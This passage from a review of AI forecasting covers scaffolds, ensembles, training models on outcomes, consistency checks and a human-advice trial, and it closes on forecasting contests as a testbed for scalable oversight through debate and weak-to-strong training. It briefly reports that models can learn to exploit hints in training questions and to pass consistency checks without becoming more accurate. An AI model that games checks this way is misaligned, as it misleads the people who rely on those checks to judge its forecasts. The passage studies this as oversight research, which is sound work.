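| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 |

The notes clearly helped both Google models, mostly on market questions, but did not help OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was slightly ahead of them without notes. Nobody knows why the effect differed. One clue is that with notes, the Google models' repeated forecasts on the same market question varied much less, while GPT-5.4's varied slightly more. A developer who puts a different model in a successful scaffold may therefore not get the same benefit.

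The complete BLF system also beat Cassi's by 2.4 points on the Brier Index. Cassi's forecasts were real submissions from October and November 2025, while BLF answered the same questions afterwards with a model that Google released later. This weakens the comparison, because BLF's lead could come from the newer model, from leaks that the filters missed, or from a better scaffold.

### When more forecasters stop helping

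A team of bots can forecast better than the best single bot, but adding too many bots makes it worse. In spring 2026 the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the team of Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until scores levelled off at about 50 bots. The difference was larger in summer, when Wilson reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The full field was about as far behind the Pros as the best ten bots had been in 2024.

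A small example shows why. Recall that a forecaster's expected Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, plus an amount that nobody can avoid. Suppose each good bot misses the true probability by 0.2, as a typical error, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Its average squared error is 0.04. If n such bots average their forecasts, and the correlation between any two bots' errors is r, the team's average squared error is

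0.04 × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the bots' errors are independent, their correlation r is 0, and the team's error shrinks towards zero as the team grows. But bots read the same news and often run on the same models, so their errors tend to be correlated. If r is 0.5, a team of four bots has an error of 0.025, and even a team of a thousand has an error above 0.02.

Now add a fifth bot to the four.

| Team | Average squared error |
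|---|---|
| Four good bots | 0.025 |
| Plus another good bot with correlated errors | 0.024 |
| Plus a weak bot with correlated errors | 0.029 |
| Plus a weak bot with independent errors | 0.020 |

If a weak bot with a typical error of 0.3 joins a team of bots whose typical error is 0.2, it makes the team worse when it makes much the same mistakes as the others, but helps more than another good bot would when its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Taking the median instead of the mean limits the damage from a few bad bots, but it can't help once they are in the majority.

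Some developers look for models whose forecasts differ from the rest. Nostreambot, the best open-source bot of spring 2026, takes the median of forecasts from several leading models. It includes Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, because Grok's forecasts have a low correlation with the others'. Mantic has tested a combination of four models that also includes Grok.

An equal vote is a sensible choice if the members are about equally good. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose to let each model decide how much its forecast should count on each question. The model places a bet w along with its forecast and receives

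w × (its score − the others' score − cw)

where c is a constant that makes large bets expensive. If the model expects to beat the others by A points, its best bet is A/(2c). A model that expects to win by twice as much should bet twice as much, and one that expects to lose should bet nothing. The bets then serve as the weights in a weighted average. In experiments on exam questions and a forecasting benchmark, this was about as accurate as methods in which a central program sets the weights. Luo and colleagues present the match as a success, because their method doesn't need access to the models' private information. For a developer who controls every model in the team, it offers no clear gain in accuracy.

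The best way to combine the answers is also unsettled. Cassi and the AIA Forecaster each have a model read the other models' reasoning and make the final forecast. *Agentic Forecasting* tried the AIA method in preliminary tests and found it worse than a plain average.

### How much a scaffold is worth

For a long time, elaborate scaffolds made little difference. Metaculus's own bots search for news once and use the single prompt described above, yet one of them won the tournament in early 2025, though none was in the top ten by 2026.

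| Season | Best single-prompt bot's model | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | o1 | 1st of 45 |
| April to June 2025 | o3 | 2nd of 96 |
| Autumn 2025 | not given | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 18th of 173 |

Metaculus concludes that other developers have learned to write better scaffolds. In its autumn 2025 survey, 34 of 39 bot makers used one of the leading models. Metaculus says that the choice of scaffold made a much larger difference once nearly everyone had a good model.

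The ranks show a clear change between mid-2025 and the autumn. The fall from 14th to 18th is much weaker evidence of a change, since the field also grew and both ranks are just outside the top tenth.

Some of the advantage that Metaculus attributes to scaffolds in the spring result may instead come from newer models. Metaculus left its own bots unchanged during the season, but other developers could upgrade theirs. The ten best bots whose makers answered the spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine of them used GPT-5.4, while the best single-prompt bot used GPT-5.1.

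*AI forecasting in 2026* reports a cleaner comparison from the autumn, when scaffolded bots and a plain Metaculus bot both ran GPT-5. The five best scaffolded bots beat the plain one by 5 to 11 points per question. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold added the equivalent of six months to a year of model progress. The review estimates nine months, which is probably somewhat too high for a typical good scaffold because the five bots were picked after the results were known.

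Good engineering doesn't seem to require a large team, since hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026. But small bugs can cancel the gains from clever design. Nostreambot's maker found that the bot had lost 80 points on a single question because of an error with units, and about 150 by missing ten questions. For comparison, 66 points separated the ninth and tenth bots in spring 2026.

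### What bot makers say they do

Metaculus also asks developers what their bots do and checks which practices go with high scores. Its *What AI forecasting strategy works best* tested 33 features of the spring 2026 bots that had answered at least 100 questions. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast was most closely related to a high score (correlation 0.42, p = 0.007).

Four of the 33 features had p-values below 0.05, where one or two would be expected by chance if none of the features mattered. None of the four remained significant after the same correction for multiple tests that Dominus used on ForecastBench. The surveys also can't establish cause, because a developer who installs the newest model probably takes more care over everything else.

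Comparing the two most recent surveys is more informative than either one alone, because a practice that really works should keep working.

| Practice | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
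| Hours spent on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The two strongest findings among the autumn prize winners no longer held in spring. That is a good reason not to copy a list of winners' habits, although the surveys covered different groups of bots and so aren't a strict replication. Capping still makes sense in theory, and the spring bots may have made fewer of the wild mistakes it protects against.

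Looking up similar questions was more consistently linked to better results. In autumn, 34% of the prize winners did this, compared with none of the other respondents. In spring, bots that checked similar questions or prediction markets again tended to score higher (r = 0.34, p = 0.031 before the correction). Their higher scores could come from useful information about how often such events happen, or simply from access to other people's forecasts.

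### Training a model on outcomes

Instead of improving the scaffold, developers can train the model itself to forecast. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Forecasting suits this method well because the program can score forecasts against the outcomes of resolved questions, so nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

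Suppose the training question is whether a minister would resign by June, and she did. Without being given the outcome, the model writes four separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. The program gives each one a reward of 1 minus its Brier score, then subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.775.

| Forecast | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | +0.215 |
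| 70% | 0.91 | +0.135 |
| 60% | 0.84 | +0.065 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.415 |

Training makes the first three lines of reasoning more likely in future and the last one less likely. This method is called GRPO, and Turtel and colleagues applied it to yes/no forecasting questions in 2025, with the Brier score as the reward. On any single question, it favours the line of reasoning that gave the correct outcome the highest probability, even if the reasoning was poor. Over thousands of questions, overconfident forecasts lose more than they gain, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

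The original version of GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues left out this step in related work because it would exaggerate trivial differences between nearly identical forecasts.

Training on yes/no questions often reinforces bad reasoning, because a model that is only guessing is still right half the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions with no list of options, such as who would be the new prime minister of Ukraine by July 17, 2025.

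Training the forecasting model required far more questions than people write, so questions were generated from news articles. One model drafted up to three questions from each of about 248,000 articles. A second checked that the article settled the answer, chose the best question and rewrote any wording that gave the answer away. Only 52,183 of nearly 745,000 drafts were kept. Training on questions that still contained hints made the forecasting model worse, possibly because it had learned to look for the hints.

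The trained model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The Brier part of its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the model states its true chance of being right, its expected reward works out as

q × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − q) × q² = q²

When a model's best guess on a hard question has a 10% chance of being right, stating that probability earns an average Brier reward of only 0.01. A random name with a stated probability of 0% earns 0, so the model has hardly any reason to look for a good guess. Chandak and colleagues therefore add one point for a correct answer, which raises the average reward for the best guess to 0.11. The model still does best by stating an honest probability, because the extra point doesn't depend on the probability it states. The researchers found that rewarding accuracy alone made the model's probabilities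 less reliable, while the Brier reward alone discouraged it from exploring answers to hard questions.

The result was OpenForecaster8B, a small model that anyone can download. On questions from May to August 2025, it matched much larger commercial models in both accuracy and calibration. This was a careful backtest. The underlying model came out in April 2025, and the system could read only archived news from at least a month before each question resolved. But the test questions, like Daily Oracle's, came from news articles about events that had already happened, and the system was compared only with other models, not with people.

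Mantic has trained a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, using a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that training raised the model's score on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On this scale, always answering 50% on yes/no questions scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. For yes/no questions, the improvement is like giving the actual outcome a 69% probability instead of 65%. That would be a useful gain, but it also comes from a backtest. When the review appeared in May 2026, Mantic hadn't used the four-model team that includes the trained model in live contests, so this training may not have contributed to Mantic's good results in Metaculus tournaments.

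Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B, which reached first place on Prophet Arena's sports questions, has a mixed live record. In a backtest on Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model without the training. But its live forecasts for one ForecastBench round in November 2025 had a Brier Index of 69.3. According to *Agentic Forecasting*, a simple rule with no language model would have scored 70.8 by copying market prices and using historical frequencies for the dataset questions. The difference isn't significant, but Foresight-32B showed no sign of beating the rule.

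Training would be quicker if the target were the crowd's forecast, which is available before a question resolves. Metaculus tried this by searching for a better prompt instead of training a model. The prompt it found brought GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the crowd's than the old prompt did. But in the live tournament that autumn, over about 350 questions, the new prompt scored lower, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the old one.

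## Judging a forecast before the outcome is known

A contest can score a forecast only after the outcome is known, which is too late for anyone who has to act on the forecast before then. Suppose an AI system gives a 30% chance that the Cavendish will fall below half of world banana exports by 2034, and a fruit company has to decide this year whether to plant another variety. The company can check the system's record on earlier questions, but most of those resolved within months, and this one may stay open for eight years.

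Before the outcome is known, a person or weaker model may have to decide how far to trust an AI system's forecast. They can test whether the system's forecasts are consistent with one another, compare them with forecasts from people they trust, or combine them with their own.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

A judge who can't tell whether a forecast is right may still be able to show that two forecasts can't both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such contradictions to test systems that are better than the people supervising them. For example, a system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives only 40% for the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the judge can't tell which.

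Chess engines have been better than people for years, so the researchers tried the idea on them first. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Yet the estimate of a player's winning chances from Leela Chess Zero, which plays far above human level, sometimes shifted by as much as 69% after such a change. Even a beginner can see that one of the two estimates must be badly wrong. These failures were rare in randomly chosen positions, but a program that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many.

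Fluri and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, each in several versions, including the Cavendish question in two wordings that should get the same answer. The table gives the share of cases that the researchers counted as strong violations.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
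| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 except on the last rule, Bayes' rule. The researchers take this as a sign that complicated checks could keep exposing errors in much better models. But the results aren't quite comparable, because the threshold for a strong violation was lower for Bayes' rule. For the first two rules, it was a mismatch of more than 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the mismatch before applying the same limit of 0.2, so anything above 4 points counted. This probably explains some of GPT-4's high failure rate on that rule.

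### A sure profit

Suppose a system makes these forecasts before an American election:

- The Democrats win the House: 60%
- The Democrats win the Senate: 50%
- They win both: 40%
- They win at least one: 80%

None of the four looks odd by itself. But for any two events,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

because adding the chances of A and B counts the case where both happen twice. The system's forecasts add up to 110% on the left and 120% on the right.

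A bettor could exploit this if the system had to trade at its own probabilities, with contracts that pay $1 if the event happens. She would buy the House and Senate contracts for a total of $1.10 and sell contracts on "both" and "at least one" for a total of $1.20.

| Result | She collects | She pays out | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats win neither | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| They win one | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
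| They win both | $2 | $2 | $0.10 |

The true probabilities would never allow a sure profit, so at least one of the four forecasts must be wrong.

At fixed prices, she could repeat the trade forever, and a tiny mismatch would be worth as much as a huge one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore imagine a market maker whose price moves as she trades. If she moves the price from p to p′, she earns ln p′ − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Their arbitrage measure is the largest profit that she can guarantee herself. For an event with a forecast of a and its opposite with a forecast of b, it comes to

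−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is zero if a and b add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.01, the researchers' threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but give about 0.06. Near 0% and 100%, a small change in probability is a large change in the odds, so the bettor can earn more from the same mismatch.

Models often exceeded the threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, did so on 58% of its pairs of opposites from Metaculus and Manifold questions.

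### Does inconsistency predict error?

A consistency check helps judge accuracy only if forecasters who fail it also tend to be wrong. Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on ten consistency rules. All the questions had resolved by late August 2024, so the team could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that the more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate.

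| Rule | Metaculus and Manifold questions | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The addition rule from the election example was almost useless as a guide to accuracy, while the multiplication rule in the first row worked well on both sets of questions. One likely reason is that a forecaster can pass many of the checks by hedging. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including the addition rule, but fails the multiplication rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The three checks this forecaster fails had the three highest correlations on the news questions.

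The 0.92 correlation is still weaker evidence than it looks. It is the best result out of ten rules, it comes from a small set of forecasters, and the researchers acknowledge that better models are better at both consistency and forecasting. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with Brier scores, not much lower than the arbitrage measure's 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten rules combined. Ranking these forecasters by their exam results would therefore have worked nearly as well as ranking them by the arbitrage measure. A different measure of inconsistency had stronger correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. It is based on how far the forecasts were from what repeated simulations of the future could plausibly produce.

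These correlations compare forecasters with each other, so they may help a judge choose between two systems, but they don't show whether a particular forecast from the better one is right. It is also unknown whether the correlations hold over longer periods, which matter most to a judge who can't wait for the outcome. The researchers have prepared 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

### Consistent and wrong

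Suppose the true chances in the election example are 60%, 50%, 40% and 70%. The inconsistent system got three of them exactly right and was ten points too high on the fourth. A rival system gives 20%, 10%, 5% and 25%. The first two and the last two each add up to 30%, and no bettor can make a sure profit from these forecasts. But the rival's expected Brier score is 0.16 worse than a perfect forecaster's, while the inconsistent system's is only 0.0025 worse.

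The rival may have believed a false report of a scandal. One false belief can lower all four forecasts without making them contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues also warn that people shouldn't fully trust future models just because they pass simple checks.

An inconsistency sets a minimum for the error. The true probabilities satisfy the rules, so a set of forecasts is at least as far from the truth as it is from the nearest set that satisfies them. In the election example, that nearest set is 62.5%, 52.5%, 37.5% and 77.5%, so the system's forecasts must typically be off by at least 2.5 points. Checking consistency can't set a maximum, because even a perfectly consistent forecaster can be wrong by any amount.

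The same reasoning suggests that inconsistent forecasts can be repaired easily by replacing them with the nearest consistent ones. This always brings the set as a whole closer to the truth, or at least no further from it, but it can make individual forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least one point at 40%, and by at least five points at 50%. These can't both be right, and the nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it worse.

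Earlier attempts to make models' forecasts more consistent had disappointing results. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question, its rate of strong violations between opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate between reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of a small OpenAI model to fit the consistency rules they had targeted. The forecasts became more consistent on those rules, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

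Yuan and colleagues, some of whom work at the Bridgewater laboratory that built the AIA Forecaster, did better in November 2026. They had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast ForecastBench questions, along with related questions that another model had written. These covered the opposite of the original event, alternatives to it, and stricter or looser versions of it. GPT-5.1's forecasts were still very inconsistent. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on earlier outcomes then read all the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revised the forecasts. The researchers also tried several simpler methods for comparison.

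| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations between opposites and alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model that rewrites the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

A judge who chose by consistency alone would have picked one of the last two methods, and the untrained rewrite made the forecasts less accurate than the originals. Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, presumably because two contradictory numbers don't show which one is based on better evidence.

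Averaging ten runs, without reconciling any forecasts, gave about 70% of the improvement in accuracy, so having more forecasts may account for much of the gain. The test was a backtest that relied on a search engine's date filters. The trained model reads what GPT-5.1 found for every related question, so one leaked page could affect a whole group of forecasts. Once developers train a system to be consistent, its consistency is a less useful sign of accuracy, because the system may have learned to pass the checks without learning more about the world.

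### Asking what other experts will say

Organisers can also reward forecasters before the outcome is known through reciprocal scoring, which pays them for predicting the median forecast of another skilled team working on the same question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might produce honest answers because a team that expects the others to aim for accuracy can best predict their forecasts by finding the most accurate answer it can. The method also works on questions that can never resolve, such as what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted.

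Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method in an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives. Those who predicted other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the incentive works, although researchers can only measure accuracy on questions that resolve. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range risks and for assessing things that have no outcome, such as how insightful an explanation is.

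Reciprocal scoring depends on the reference team being about as good as anyone available. Suppose skilled human forecasters give an event a 30% chance, while an AI system has good reason to believe the chance is 60%. The table compares the AI system's penalties if it is right about both the human forecast and the event's probability.

| The system's answer | Penalty for distance from the human median | Expected Brier score |
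|---|---|---|
| 60%, its real belief | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 30%, the human median | 0 | 0.33 |

The Brier score rewards a system for reporting its own probability estimate, but reciprocal scoring rewards it for matching the human forecasts. The more relevant information the system has that the humans lack, the more its reciprocal score suffers when it reports its own estimate. ForecastBench's original scoring of open questions had the same flaw.

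A judge could instead treat a large disagreement with the experts as a warning, without rewarding the system. This works while the experts are more accurate than the system. Suppose the experts' median typically misses the true probability by 0.2, the system misses it by 0.3, and their errors are unrelated. The average squared distance between the two forecasts is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and about 70% of it comes from the system's errors. If the system improves until it typically misses by 0.1, the average squared distance falls to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and 80% of it comes from the experts' errors. Most large disagreements then occur because the experts are wrong, so a judge who sides with them makes her decisions worse.

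No published study seems to have tested reciprocal scoring with a system that outperforms its reference group. A reference group of other AI systems would be closer to the system in skill, but AI systems' errors tend to be correlated, so each could predict the others' forecasts very well while all of them were wrong.

### People with a good or a bad adviser

A judge usually reads an AI system's forecast, asks the system a few questions and makes up her own mind. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a randomised trial with 991 people recruited online. In its research review, Metaculus cites the 24% to 28% improvement in accuracy found in this trial.

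In November 2023, the participants forecast six numbers for the end of the year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Everyone could consult a chatbot, but the researchers secretly varied which one. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a much weaker model that wouldn't make forecasts.

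The researchers measured people's errors in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good adviser and 0.64 with the flawed one. The 28% improvement was therefore in the group with the flawed adviser, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups wasn't significant (p = 0.39).

The researchers asked both versions of the adviser for direct forecasts, and the flawed one was further from the truth on all six questions.

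| Question | Good adviser's own error | Flawed adviser's own error | People's error, control | People's error, good adviser | People's error, flawed adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the bitcoin network | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
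| New AI research papers | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The bitcoin question had a large effect on the averages. Many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin and gave numbers far too low. People with the flawed adviser gave much higher numbers and so came closer. When the researchers left this question out, the average error was 0.67 in the control group, 0.47 with the flawed adviser and 0.40 with the good one, and the good adviser's lead became significant (p = 0.024). They decided on this analysis after seeing the data, so it is suggestive at best.

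The trial didn't test whether people can tell good advice from bad, because each participant saw only one adviser and had nothing to compare it with. On the migrant question, people who used the flawed adviser did about as well as the control group, even though the adviser's own forecast was nearly six times too high. This doesn't show that they recognised the advice as bad. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit came simply from discussing numbers and uncertainty, rather than from the quality of the forecasts. The more skilled forecasters also gained no more from either adviser than the less skilled ones, although the test of skill was very short.

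Without the bitcoin question, the group median scored an average of 0.11 with the good adviser, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the flawed adviser, where lower is better. So although the flawed adviser reduced the average error, it worsened the median. Perhaps even a bad adviser keeps people from making wild guesses, which dominate an average, but pulls more sensible forecasts in the wrong direction. An organisation that gave all its analysts the same flawed adviser could then end up with a worse collective forecast, even if the average analyst improved.

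The trial also can't show whether people forecast better with a chatbot than without one, because the control group had one too. The participants were members of the public using GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model that was not a better forecaster than skilled people. The results are therefore weak evidence of how experts would handle advice from a system that usually outperforms them.

### When a weaker forecaster still helps

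A judge can combine her own forecast with the system's instead of choosing between them, so the important question is whether the weaker of the two adds anything. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) studied this with the roles reversed. They took 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a human crowd or a statistical model, and asked how much four fairly weak language models could improve it.

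If g is the existing forecast and f is the model's, the combined forecast is

h = g + λ(f − g)

where λ is the share of the distance that the combined forecast moves towards the model. The best λ depends on whether the existing forecast tends to be too high when the model's is lower, and too low when the model's is higher.

For example, suppose a market gives 70% to each of a large number of events. The model gives 50% to half of them, which happen 66% of the time, and 90% to the other half, which happen 74% of the time. The market is 4 points off and the model is 16 points off, so the model is the worse forecaster. But moving the market's forecasts a fifth of the way towards the model's gives 66% and 74%, which exactly match how often the events happen. This works because the model's forecasts correctly separate the more likely events from the less likely ones, even though they exaggerate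 the difference.

The real gains were smaller. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, compared with 0.076 for the existing forecasts corrected for past biases. Combining all the forecasts, with weights based on earlier outcomes, gave 0.073, an improvement of 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The model forecasts came from a backtest, so memorised answers may have contributed a little. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the improvement was similar in size but not significant.

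The models helped most on questions where few people had taken part. The combined forecast moved about 20% of the way towards the models in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, but only 3% in the quarter with the most. A busy market probably already reflects most of the information a language model has.

Tiwari and colleagues used a program, not human judges, to calculate the weights from past results. Their work therefore shows what a judge could gain from a weaker forecaster, but not that people could find the right weights themselves. The formula also applies when the weaker forecaster is a person and the stronger one is an AI system. The person can improve the system's forecast if her own tends to differ from it in the direction of the truth, even if hers is usually less accurate.

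How long people will be able to improve on AI forecasts is uncertain. Schoenegger and colleagues point to chess, where they say human help made a real difference to computers' play only from 1994 to 2004, before computers became much stronger than people. Human forecasters may keep an advantage for longer if they have information that isn't online, such as what a minister said at a private dinner.

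Whether a judge sees the system's forecast before making her own may also matter. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the language models the existing forecast first, the models became more accurate, but the possible gain from combining their forecasts with the existing one fell by about half. The models had moved towards the existing forecast and lost some of the independent information that made them useful. People might well do the same, in which case a judge should write down her own forecast first.

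An AI system's stated confidence deserves little weight, because it was no better than chance at predicting when the system would beat the existing forecast. Past results on similar questions were a better guide. Given one case where a system beat the existing forecast and one where it didn't, they identified the right one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But such a record takes time to build, and hardly any exists for questions that stay open until 2034.

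## Whether these contests can test oversight of better forecasters

The fruit company's trouble with the banana forecast is a small example of the problem AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise a system when they can't check its answers unaided. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one that sounds good, they will reward both. Forecasting contests might help researchers study this problem, because people can't check the forecasts when they are made but can a few months later.

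### Judges who know less than the system

Researchers can't tell whether supervision of an AI model worked if nobody can tell whether the model's answers are right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way around this, now known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is better than one group of people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model, and the experts grade the results. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a version in 2022 and found that people who could talk to an unreliable chatbot did better on test questions than either the chatbot or the people alone.

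Experts are no longer clearly better forecasters than the best AI systems, but outcomes can replace expert judgment as the standard for grading forecasts. A test of oversight can pair a member of the public with a system that forecasts better than she does, then score both against what happens.

Debate is one kind of help, proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw herself will recognise it once an opponent points it out. A team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup*.

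Forecasts need a slightly different debate format. On a question of fact, one debater defends the truth. But if an event has a 30% chance, neither "it will happen" nor "it won't" is the right answer. The debaters could instead argue about whether the chance is higher or lower than a given figure, and leave the judge to choose a probability.

The latest evidence on debate is mildly encouraging for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%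 (p = 0.028). When a single copy argued for one of the statements, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

However, the judges had only two statements to choose from, and about half of the judges were deliberately selected because they held a mistaken belief about the topic. The percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers out of 92, and the second score isn't significantly better than guessing. So debate corrected some false beliefs, but the judges were still far from reliable.

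Weaker AI models gained less than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall wasn't quite statistically significant. This matters for planning experiments because AI judges are much cheaper than human ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker models as stand-ins for people in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, but the results from Carro's team suggest that such stand-ins may not show how people would perform.

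In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's answers. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the answers of a much smaller model and found that it often did better than the smaller model. A similar test with forecasts could train one copy of a strong model on amateurs' probabilities and another on real outcomes. Suppose the amateurs have a Brier score of 0.22, the copy trained on their forecasts 0.17, and the copy trained on outcomes 0.14. Training on the amateurs' forecasts has then closed 0.05 of the 0.08 gap between the amateurs and the copy trained on outcomes, or about 60%.

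### The case for forecasting

Forecasting contests can test oversight if the system forecasts better than the judge, the judge has to decide how far to trust it before the question resolves, and both can later be scored against what happened, without relying on the judge's opinion. Researchers can then try different kinds of supervision and see which leaves judges with the best forecasts.

An experiment can easily give the system an advantage over its judges by using members of the public, whom many models now outscore on ForecastBench. With Pros as judges, that advantage is doubtful, because the best bots have only drawn level with them and may never do much better. According to Astral Codex Ten, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical about superintelligent AI, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that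 most of the remaining error is due to chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. If they are right, nobody will ever need to supervise a forecaster far better than the Pros, but experiments with weaker judges would still work.

The reason to use live questions is that the judge doesn't know the outcome. For a backtest, researchers can choose a model trained before the events, but they can't recruit people who haven't seen the past year's news.

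Forecasts are graded against outcomes, which don't depend on whether the judge found an argument convincing. Somebody still has to apply the resolution criteria, but that is usually much easier than judging the forecast.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) comes closest to proposing such a test. It suggests practising scalable oversight and weak-to-strong methods on forecasting and strategic analysis. It also calls for experiments on which arguments, and which ways of breaking a question into parts, help people reach the truth where checking is hard. The funder Coefficient Giving showed a similar interest in its *Request for Proposals*, which invited studies of how much better informed people are after using an AI model, as well as work on forecasting systems. In February 2026, the funder announced that it was closing its forecasting fund but would still consider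 the proposals it had received.

Nobody appears to have published a full experiment of this kind. The trial by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues used live questions and a deliberately flawed adviser, but it didn't compare ways of supervising a stronger forecaster. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) let different language models discuss their forecasts, which improved their log scores by about 4%, but it didn't have a weaker judge decide which model to believe.

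### A possible experiment

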